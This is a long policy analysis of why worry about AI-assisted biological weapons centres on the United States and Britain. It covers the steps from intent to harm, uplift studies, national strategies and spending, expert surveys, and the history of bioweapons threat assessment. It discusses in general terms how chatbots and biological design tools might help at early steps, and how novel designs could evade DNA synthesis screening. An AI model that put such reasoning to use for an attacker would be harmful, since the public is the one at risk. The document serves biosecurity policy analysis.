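# Why concern about AI-enabled biological risk concentrated in the United States and Britain

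## What the concern is and how its location could be explained

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence makes it easier to produce or improve a biological weapon, or causes similar harm by accident. A biological weapon uses a living organism, or a toxin made by one, to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, points out that the ban depends on the purpose of the work, not the technique, so a weapon built with AI's help is as illegal as any other.

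Governments took up the AI part of the problem in 2023, and Britain and the United States did most of the early work. Britain set up an expert taskforce on advanced AI models and then, in November, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests such models. In an October executive order, the White House told federal agencies to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, reviews what policymakers had done up to early 2025. Nearly every item on its list is American or British, and the European Union gets a short paragraph. All eight authors work at American institutions, which may explain some of the imbalance. Still, the pattern needs explaining, because nearly every country has biologists and access to chatbots.

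### The steps from intention to harm

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes making a biological weapon as a chain of steps, drawn from biosecurity work of 2020. Someone forms a harmful intention, then an idea of what sort of agent to use, and then finds information such as the genome sequence of a pathogen (an organism that causes disease). The person then has to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work that turns the information into a live agent, grow and test the agent, and release it. Failure at any step ends the attempt. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats accidents as a separate scenario that begins with legitimate research and has its own planning and physical stages.

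In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then at Oxford, distinguished two kinds of AI that could matter here. The first is the language model, a general AI system trained mainly on text, such as the ones behind chatbots. It bears most directly on the early steps of suggesting ideas, gathering scattered information, putting it in plain words and planning how to obtain materials. It can also help to plan a release or coach someone through laboratory work, but it can't do the laboratory work itself.

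How much the coaching helps depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that written instructions convey poorly. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. The first is muscle memory, which a chatbot probably won't provide. The second is small adjustments that could be written down but haven't been, and the third comes only from combining several people's specialities. He thinks AI could supply a good part of the last two. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, whose lead biologist had the relevant protocols for making a harmless anthrax strain dangerous and still failed. An assistant that could troubleshoot might have helped him succeed, though there is no way to test this.

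A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that scientists use to predict or design biological molecules. It mainly helps turn an idea into a design, and it may reduce the number of candidates that need testing. It could also affect access to materials. DNA suppliers check what sequence a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice called synthesis screening, but a design tool might produce something harmful that resembles no known threat, which the sequence check could miss. In Sandbrink's framework, language models increase the number of people who could do harm, while design tools increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do.

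How much AI helps depends a good deal on who is using it. In *AI and Biorisk*, a CSET explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, Batalis judged that chatbots would offer novices convenience, and that novices would most likely aim at a known biological agent. Trained scientists would not need a chatbot for that, but they could use design tools, which novices were unlikely to manage. That last point has since weakened. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that language models working as agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) can handle the first stages of operating such tools. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several design tools across a whole workflow.

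The physical steps remain the strongest reason for doubt. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that design tools help most with ideas and designs and don't necessarily make physical production easier. It also found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local, and that none could design a virus from scratch. The finding about viruses was soon outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which a biological model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, though one that infects bacteria and not people. Any government's judgement on this subject therefore has to be read in light of when it was made.

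### Uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available means, usually the internet alone. The comparison matters because much of what a chatbot can tell a novice is already public. Batalis lists school biology courses, university training videos, a student competition in synthetic biology with more than 75,000 past participants, and scientific papers that give the catalogue numbers of their materials. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and ways of obtaining them. The exercise had no second group searching the web, so it can't show what the chatbots added. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) has a better design, in which one group uses a chatbot and the internet, another uses only the internet,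 and both carry out a real laboratory procedure.

People use the word "uplift" in different senses, several of which are collected in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for differences between one version of a model and the next, with no human in the comparison. A company safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a more useful definition, since it requires help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". An official who reads that a model "provides uplift" therefore needs to find out what the model was compared with.

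There is also a gap between uplift on a task and danger to the public. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) tries to estimate that danger with a simple model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. He starts with the number of people who have a given level of training, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share would get past the police and other defences, what share would try in a given year, what share of attacks would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan the attack, his estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

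The second figure has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Someone who believed the lowest figure would want very different policies from someone who believed the highest, even if both accepted the same test results. The five superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) and six subject experts who reviewed the model gave similar medians, also with wide ranges. The estimate also assumes a given amount of uplift and doesn't address whether any AI model provides that much.

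Better evidence is hard to get, partly for legal reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons work risk breaking national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often substitute harmless tasks. Governments classify much of the relevant data. This has a consequence for geography, because a government without access to secret results may look sceptical when it is only less informed. (Or the secret results may be unimpressive. Outsiders can't tell.)

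### What counts as concern, and what doesn't

Outsiders have to infer a government's concern from its official statements, rules, tests of AI models, and spending. Sundaram points to much the same signs, namely speeches, strategy documents and investment.

One of these four measures can change while another does not. The American executive order of 2023 was both a statement and a rule. It described models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological weapons, and it required developers to report large models trained mainly on biological sequences. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but as Pannu and colleagues note, the testing institute set up under it stayed open. Britain's record on tests is longer and steadier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's evaluations of advanced models from November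 2023.

Many of the relevant rules are mainly about biology and only secondarily about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two American examples. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers a design made on a computer when someone plans to turn it into a dangerous agent, but it mostly does not cover purely computational work. A November 2026 policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, and its duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Counting both policies fully as evidence of concern about AI would overstate American concern.

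A country that scores low on all four measures may still be concerned. Its government may have said nothing publicly because its work is secret or because it doesn't know about the risk, or it may have published in a language that foreign researchers don't read.

A different attitude is to consider the matter and give it low priority. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project, carried out before chatbots arrived, with participants from over 30 academic life-science institutes. Most participants rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

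Explicit disbelief goes further, since it means examining a specific claim and rejecting it. Peppin and colleagues did this in 2024, concluding that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biology. So did the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which they quote as saying in January 2024 that language models did not then significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon.

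A government may worry a great deal about biological risks, such as natural epidemics and laboratory leaks, without worrying about those enabled by AI. The Swiss participants stressed that their laboratories already followed strict biosafety rules, which they thought covered much of the security problem as well. A survey limited to AI and weapons would miss all of this.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

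The simplest explanation is that the most capable AI companies are in the United States and Britain, and officials regulate what is near them. If so, concern should appear where there are frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general AI models), and not before they arrive. This prediction holds only for language models, which few companies build. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, so concern would be widespread if the presence of any relevant developer were enough. France and Canada also have companies that build general language models, Mistral and Cohere, and employees of both co-wrote Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review.

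Another possible explanation is that a few funders paid for biosecurity research in particular places, and the people they paid raised the alarm. If so, concern should have appeared after the grants were made, first at the funded institutions, and there should be little of it in countries without funding. The timing matters most, because funders may well have chosen people who were already worried.

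Another possible explanation is that officials may have framed the threat this way long before AI. In that case, the fear that technology will put weapons in the hands of amateurs should predate AI, and it does, at least among scholars. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, calls it a "myth" that home biology enthusiasts could offer knowledge and equipment to bioterrorists, and traces the idea to papers from 2003 and 2008. The argument about chatbots is nearly the same. But for this explanation to work, officials in the two countries must also have held this fear, and held it more firmly than officials elsewhere.

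Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy changes the chance that another adopts it. It should leave traces in documents, because later texts would borrow phrases, definitions and thresholds from earlier ones. Such traces are easy to find within the United States. For example, NSCEB (2024), a paper by the biotechnology commission, credits Batalis's explainer with the words "Adopted from". Traces are harder to find across borders. Even if they are found, diffusion can explain only how concern spread, so the first government's concern needs another explanation.

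The remaining possible explanation is that other countries examined the evidence and doubted it. If so, there should be published assessments that set out the claim and give reasons for rejecting it. The lack of a programme or funding is not enough to show doubt. Doubt should also be noticeably more common outside the United States and Britain than inside them, though the American commission's statement already complicates that prediction.

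These explanations are hard to tell apart because there are few countries to compare and the supposed causes occur together in the same two. For example, Sandbrink wrote his paper at a British university, and Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for his doctoral research. He introduced the term "biological design tools" in June 2023. Batalis was using it in Washington that autumn, and the American commission was using it by January. This episode fits both the explanation based on grants and the one based on diffusion.

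Even the international evidence has this problem. Bengio and colleagues produced their survey under a mandate from the nations at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, and 29 nations nominated advisers to it. A government that cites the survey may have weighed the evidence itself, or it may be repeating a view it took from a process that began in Britain. The most useful cases are therefore those where the possible causes are not all present together, such as a country with a frontier developer but no grants, or an official warning that came before either.

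## How uneven the concern is: counts of strategies, spending and surveys

So far, the main evidence that the concern is mostly American and British is a single review by authors based in America. A count covering many countries is a better test, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit working on nuclear and biological dangers, has published one for the Global South.

### What 141 governments have written down

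NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* covers 141 countries. Of these, 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. NTI found the same omission in the African Union's draft AI policy and in the guide to AI governance and ethics from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states.

The article gives no date or method for the count. NTI probably made it between late 2023 and early 2025, since the article cites the November 2023 Bletchley Declaration and suggests using the February 2025 Paris AI summit to press for regulation. The missing method matters more, because a reader can't tell what NTI required to count a strategy as addressing biosecurity, or whether a single sentence about dangerous uses of biology would have been enough. The article also doesn't list the countries, and definitions of the Global South differ on whether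 they include China.

Of the 141 countries, 38 (27%) had an AI strategy, so the finding about biosecurity concerns 38 documents. None of the 141 had a strategy addressing the risk, but for the other 103 this only means that the government had no AI strategy at all. That doesn't show that those governments dismissed the risk, just as it doesn't show that they think AI can't affect jobs.

There is no matching figure for richer countries. NTI describes their strategies only in general terms, saying that those that mention biosecurity mostly deal with reporting requirements and plans to assess the risk, and that most of these leave out small, specialised models. So the gap between North and South could be large, or it could be only the difference between a brief mention and none. The 141 countries make up nearly three quarters of United Nations members, but the count presumably excludes most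 of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Figures for these countries would be the most useful for telling the possible explanations apart, because they have money and plenty of biologists but few frontier developers.

AI strategies may also be the wrong place to look. One of the clearest British statements on the subject is in the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on a 2023 biosecurity plan. In it, the UK government promises to consider options for a law that would reduce the risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities". A search of AI strategies alone would miss this, along with any similar statement from a health or defence ministry elsewhere.

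Strategies also lag behind practice. In the same report, British ministers admit that technology is "evolving more rapidly than traditional policy frameworks can adapt". The problem is probably worse in a country with two or three officials working on the subject. A strategy finished in 2021 could hardly discuss chatbots released later, and a government may start testing AI models long before it rewrites its strategy. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists seven countries with institutes similar to Britain's AI Security Institute: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Such an institute doesn't prove that a government worries about biology in particular, but it does mean that the country's strategy is a poor guide to what its officials are doing.

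Language is another source of error. In November 2026, a Chinese science newspaper published *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules regulating synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), which began by linking the rules to growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The article relays a report from the American journal *Science*, so it isn't evidence of official Chinese concern. But someone searching in English would miss it, along with any ministry document that used the same words.

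Even if the 38 strategies omit the subject and no other document covers it, that doesn't necessarily mean governments doubt the danger. NTI treats the omission as a failure of regulation and recommends that countries add the subject to their strategies. It also notes that companies in the Global North develop most of the models, and it urges governments in the Global South to argue for strict rules there. A government that accepted that advice might reasonably decide that its own strategy was not the place to address the problem, which would fit the explanation based on where developers are.

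### British money

Britain went well beyond mentioning the risk in a strategy when it announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative in October 2026. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and for drugs and vaccines against priority pathogens. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), gives the same figure for the lab and describes it as an independent non-profit organisation that will work with the government's agencies for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science.

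The lab's announced backing of up to £300 million includes contributions from two American companies. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that neither contribution is cash. A company sets the price of its own credits, and supplying them probably costs it less than their face value, so £200 million of credits is not comparable with £200 million of public money. It would also be odd to count the full £300 million as a measure of British concern, because two thirds of it comes from California.

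The money has a broader purpose than the lab's name suggests, and is largely for using AI against disease. The lab's first two tasks will be detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, which would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. The Cabinet Office says the research will address many biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI", but it doesn't say how much of the budget is for the danger that AI might help someone cause disease.

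The £165 million is also small next to what Britain already spends on biological threats. The UK government's progress report lists over £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, most of it for sites at Weybridge and Porton Down, and around £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy. The £165 million is about 9% of the sum for the centres alone. A government that already has the scientists, buildings and committees can add work on AI fairly cheaply. One without them would have to build these first, and might sensibly put ordinary disease surveillance ahead of AI.

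The same October package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Only part of this bears on biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of human behaviour. The biosecurity initiative was the largest item in the package at £165 million, about 30% of the total. The remaining items, listed in Reid's (2026) *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, were £130 million for cyber defence, £120 million for a fund that backs British AI, and £23 million for an institute on AI and the economy (the article prints pounds as euros).

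Ambition, as well as fear, can motivate this kind of spending. Reid describes the government's approach as partly an attempt to stay relevant in AI by acting as an "honest broker" that monitors the technology, while Britain lags behind the United States and China in building models. The Cabinet Office hopes that the lab will make Britain the world leader in AI-enabled biosecurity. The worry may still be sincere, but another country could worry as much and spend far less because it lacked that ambition or a spare £100 million.

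The British policy at least seems durable. The progress report came out in July 2026 under Keir Starmer's government, and the next government provided the October money.

### American plans and rules

In the United States, the main statement of policy since the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration warned in it that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from a Washington think tank on security policy, picks out two sets of biosecurity measures in the plan:

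- Stricter synthesis screening, along with a way for DNA suppliers to share data with each other.
- Government tests of AI models for biological and other national security risks, with a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's institute.

CSIS calls these recommendations promising but "largely high-level". They are still informative, because this administration was generally hostile to regulating AI but made an exception for biological weapons. CSIS notes that Vice President J.D. Vance had urged scepticism when large technology companies asked for regulation.

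Money is where the American commitment looks weakest. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CSIS describes both as central to the plan, and yet the administration proposed to cut both their budgets. News Times reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British government has backed its institute with £360 million. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the American one covers a single year and the British one doesn't. But even if Britain spread its money over ten years, it would be spending about £36 million a year, or roughly $48 million, which is nearly five times as much. (The United States also pays for biodefence through its health and defence departments, which the $10 million leaves out.)

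The government's later action on screening was more substantial, though it took well over a year. On 5 November 2026 it issued its synthetic DNA policy for federally funded researchers. 王 reports that the policy turns a voluntary standard into a requirement and takes effect in stages over 340 days. It also covers new benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, but not the many machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST, which has to make the policy work in a short time, would get the money to do so.

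The U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't cover privately funded work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close the gap with legislative text that already exists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, accepted that screening was necessary. But she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness for any pandemic, natural or deliberate, which is close to what Britain is funding.

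The two leading countries have taken different approaches. Britain has put far more public money into testing AI models, but its guidance on DNA synthesis screening is voluntary, and in July 2026 ministers were still deciding whether to make it law. The United States has made screening compulsory for a large group of scientists but has given its testing institute very little money. Which country ranks as more concerned therefore depends on whether one measures concern by the budgets of testing institutes or by binding rules on DNA synthesis.

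The choice of measure also affects which other countries appear concerned. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces American momentum on screening to agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry, and several biosecurity incidents. She also describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. New Zealand has no frontier AI developer, which counts against the idea that officials only regulate what is near them. The idea could still be right if New Zealand's officials were thinking mainly about DNA and hardly at all about AI, but a list of screening policies can't show whether they were.

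### What experts say when someone asks them

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a government chose to publish. For *Generative AI for Biosciences*, Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) interviewed 130 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were 43 people from industry (DNA suppliers, screening companies and AI companies), 41 academics, 29 government staff and 17 people from policy organisations. About 76% called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern, and 74% wanted clearer rules.

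About 94% of the people who write about policy and 83% of the academics were worried, compared with about two thirds of respondents from industry and government combined, a group that included DNA sellers and AI developers. Some of the screening companies accepted that AI-edited pathogens were an emerging risk but doubted that entirely new ones were imminent.

The 76% calls for some caution. The interviewers asked what "emerging risks or concerns" people expected where AI meets synthetic biology, which invited them to name some. The figure is the share of people who raised a particular theme in a loosely structured conversation, not the share who would say yes if asked whether they were worried. The other 24% didn't necessarily disagree, since some of them may have spent their half hour on other things.

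Zhang and colleagues also appear to have reversed one percentage. They write that 91.8% of the people who stressed AI misuse thought current screening inadequate. That would be about 70% of everyone they interviewed, but they report that only 47% doubted the screening. Their count of overlapping answers suggests that 91.8% is instead the share of those doubters who stressed misuse, since 56 people held both views and about 61 doubted the screening. Those 56 are only about 57% of the people who stressed misuse. Many people therefore worried about AI without calling current screening inadequate, and the experts agreed with each other less than the paper's summary implies.

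The paper doesn't report which countries its interviewees came from, which is the larger problem for comparing concern across countries. Every institution it names is American, including MIT, Stanford, the FBI, the National Institutes of Health and the US Navy, and all its authors work in the United States. The study is good evidence that worry is common among American specialists and isn't confined to a few campaigners, but it provides no evidence that specialists elsewhere worry less.

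The Swiss project, in which most participants rated the risk of misuse as very low, is hard to compare with these interviews because its discussions predate chatbots and included almost no DNA suppliers or security officials. Either difference could explain the gap even if the Swiss are no more sceptical by temperament or training. Finding out whether nationality matters would require asking similar biologists in, say, Boston, Zurich and Seoul the same question in the same year. It would help to ask for a probability, such as the chance that AI contributes to a deliberate outbreak within ten years, since "concerned" may not mean the same thing in three languages.

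## What weapons history and intelligence assessments show

If biologists in Boston are more worried about AI-enabled biological risk than those in Zurich or Seoul, their country's history with biological weapons might be the reason. The historical record can show whether American and British officials already feared, more than officials elsewhere, that biology could be used to kill huge numbers of people, and whether they extended that fear to AI.

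### Soviet defectors and the step to terrorism

Britain gave up its biological weapons programme in the 1950s, and the United States followed in 1969. The two countries and the Soviet Union then became the depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention. After joining the treaty, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Western governments knew little about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on weapons, including plague bacteria that would resist antibiotics. Britain shared this with the United States, and both governments privately pressed the Soviet government. In 1992 Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the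 United States and gave a fuller account, which included weapons made from smallpox. He later testified to Congress and, in 1999, published a memoir, *Biohazard*.

This history supports the framing explanation fairly well, because American and British officials learned first, and in most detail, how far a biological weapons programme could go. But they learned this about states, and the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, provides very little evidence of what a lone amateur could do.

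The historian of science Susan Wright traced the shift in concern from states to terrorists in a 2006 article on the Clinton administration. Much of this shift happened before anyone had attacked the United States with anthrax. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and American senators held hearings on the cult that autumn. Sam Nunn, who led the hearings, later co-founded NTI. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train local emergency services for chemical and biological attacks. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus released in New York, and asked officials how realistic it was. In 1998 he discussed the threat with a group of outside scientists and then asked Congress for more money.

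An earlier American case suggests that an attack doesn't create this kind of fear by itself. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and about 750 people fell ill. Health officials at first blamed food handlers. The full scientific account didn't appear until 1997, when the US government was already interested in bioterrorism.

### Anthrax and Iraq

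In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, under the Project BioShield Act, for drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. The money gave the United States a large number of people whose job was to think about deliberate epidemics, and no other country had as many.

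The 2001 anthrax letters are weaker evidence that amateurs could carry out a biological attack than the biodefence spending that followed might suggest. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had a very good laboratory and nearly all the knowledge that a chatbot might one day offer a novice.

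The two governments were also both wrong about Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. The British government had published similar claims the month before. The American belief in mobile weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence officers had interviewed but American officers had not. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, held up a small vial at the United Nations to show how little anthrax could cause havoc. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles and no mobile weapons laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's unconventional weapons.

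American and British officials found claims about hidden biological weapons in Iraq easy to believe. The later record on AI shows little sign that the embarrassment of being wrong made them more sceptical of similar claims. It may have had some effect in Germany, since German officials had warned that they couldn't verify what the informant Curveball told them.

### The critics and the replies to them

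By then several scholars were arguing that Washington had badly misjudged the danger. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, published the bluntest version in 2005 as *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*. He argued that officials and experts had exaggerated the threat for years by relying on what they could imagine rather than on what terrorist groups had managed to do. He also thought the exaggeration itself was dangerous. A memo by al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, supports this point. Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

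In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012), Kathleen Vogel criticized the method of American analysts, who tended to assume that once a technique exists it gets cheaper and spreads, so that anyone with the instructions can use it. She contrasted this with a "biosocial" approach, in which an analyst asks who has the skills, who taught them, and what conditions they work under. In one of her cases, the mobile laboratories in Iraq, analysts had concentrated on whether the equipment could work and had paid too little attention to whether anyone could run it.

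In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even rich states' weapons programmes had struggled with tacit knowledge. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another site had already developed, although it had the documents and some of the people. Secrecy added to the difficulty, she found, because scientists who couldn't talk freely couldn't easily solve each other's problems, and terrorists have to be even more secretive than states.

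Events supported the critics on one prediction. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No biological attack on that scale took place.

The first of three main replies comes from Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who with several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. Danzig and his colleagues accepted that the cult had failed repeatedly with biology. But it had also failed repeatedly with chemicals before it made a working nerve agent, so a group with money and patience can survive many failures, and its next attempt might succeed.

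The second reply is that something other than difficulty may have prevented attacks. After a workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reported that the near absence of biological attacks has "no good explanation" (CGSR 2026). The report describes technical barriers as seemingly low. It suggests that attackers may expect more success from bombs or chemicals, or that the taboo against biological weapons may be stronger than people think. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably disagree that there is no good explanation, since she offers one in her book.

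The last reply is that AI could change the critics' own argument. If lack of skill has stopped attackers, a machine that teaches skill could be dangerous, and Sandbrink's argument about chatbots and tacit knowledge starts from there. If the barriers were already low and attackers simply weren't interested, AI help with the technical steps should change much less. So the scholars who were most sceptical about bioterrorism gave the best reason to worry about AI, provided that AI can teach the skills they said were so hard to pass on. Laboratory trials, unlike the historical record, can test whether it can.

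The critics seem to have the better case on the evidence from before AI. They can explain Aum's failures, the slow progress of state programmes and the forecast that didn't come true. People who think the barriers are low need another explanation for why almost nobody has got past them.

### From genome editing to chatbots

Genome editing, which means changing an organism's DNA at chosen points, was the last technology to go through this process before AI. In February 2016 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, listed it under weapons of mass destruction and proliferation in his annual threat assessment. ABC7 News noted that this was its first listing there and said officials feared terrorists would use it.

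Clapper's passage was milder than that. It discussed research in countries whose regulatory or ethical standards differed from the West's and the risk of misuse, but it didn't mention terrorists. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2016) also cautioned that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. Still, American intelligence officials had clearly listed a widely used biological technique under mass-casualty weapons before chatbots arrived.

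In 2023, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande briefed White House officials on the risk. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he brought a small box of a dozen test tubes and that a chatbot had given him the recipe for turning their contents into something that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly.

Casagrande was a former United Nations weapons inspector, so he brought the older worry with him. By April 2025 he was a managing director at Deloitte Consulting, according to a Brookings Institution event programme (2025). The method also had precedents. In 1999 William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, showed a House committee a vial of harmless powder that stood in for anthrax, and Powell used a similar prop in 2003.

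The test tubes are weak evidence of uplift. They show that an expert could get a recipe from a chatbot and obtain the ingredients, but he might have found the same recipe with a search engine, and a novice might not have recognised a good one. The critics' whole argument concerns the phrase "if assembled correctly", and unassembled ingredients can't test it. But an official who has just seen the ingredients for a pandemic may not ask how people without a chatbot would have done. In October of that year the White House issued its executive order on AI, which warned about non-experts and biological weapons. The order had many other sources, and there is no good way to tell how much the briefing contributed.

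### What American intelligence agencies have published since

Published assessments suggest that intelligence agencies were not behind the American concern. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses both biological weapons and AI at length, but no passage connects the two. The agencies judged that China most likely had capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare, that the Russian threat was growing, that Iran very likely aimed to continue research on agents for offensive purposes, and that North Korea might use such weapons in a conflict or a clandestine attack. They mentioned large language models as a tool the Chinese military would probably use for fake news and deception.

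AI was much more prominent in the following year's edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), Defense One called AI a major subtheme of the assessment and recalled that the 2024 edition had mentioned hypothetical new chemical weapons. But the extra attention didn't extend to biology. The 2026 chapter on AI covers competition with China, advanced chips, targeting in recent wars and the need for people to keep control of machines. It comes closest to biology when it remarks that AI could aid "weapons and systems design".

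Conversely, in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies warn that "novel biological threats" could come from bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing, but they don't name AI. Bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, could include biological design tools if read generously.

In the 2026 assessment, the intelligence agencies associate biological weapons mainly with states, and they think most states with chemical or biological programmes developed them for tactical purposes such as targeted killings. They think a terrorist attack inside the United States would most likely come from a lone offender, but none of their examples, such as the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, used a biological weapon. The agencies don't put forward the chatbot scenario, which combines the two threats by giving a lone offender a biological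 weapon.

The assessment may leave this risk out simply because it concentrates on direct threats over roughly the next year, so something that might become serious in three years could easily be excluded. Even so, the public American warnings about AI and biology came mostly from the White House and outside experts, so if an old way of thinking shaped those warnings, intelligence agencies were not the ones who applied it in public.

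Some American specialists have applied the frame to China instead. According to an annotated reading list from CGSR (2026), Al Mauroni and Glen Cross argue in an article that biotechnology and AI could give Beijing biological weapons tailored to a particular conflict. They concede that open sources don't prove China has an active offensive programme today, but argue that it could turn its civilian research to weapons if its leaders chose to, and that Washington should plan accordingly. Their reasoning is close to what Vogel criticised, because they infer a threat mainly from what the technology and the research base would allow.

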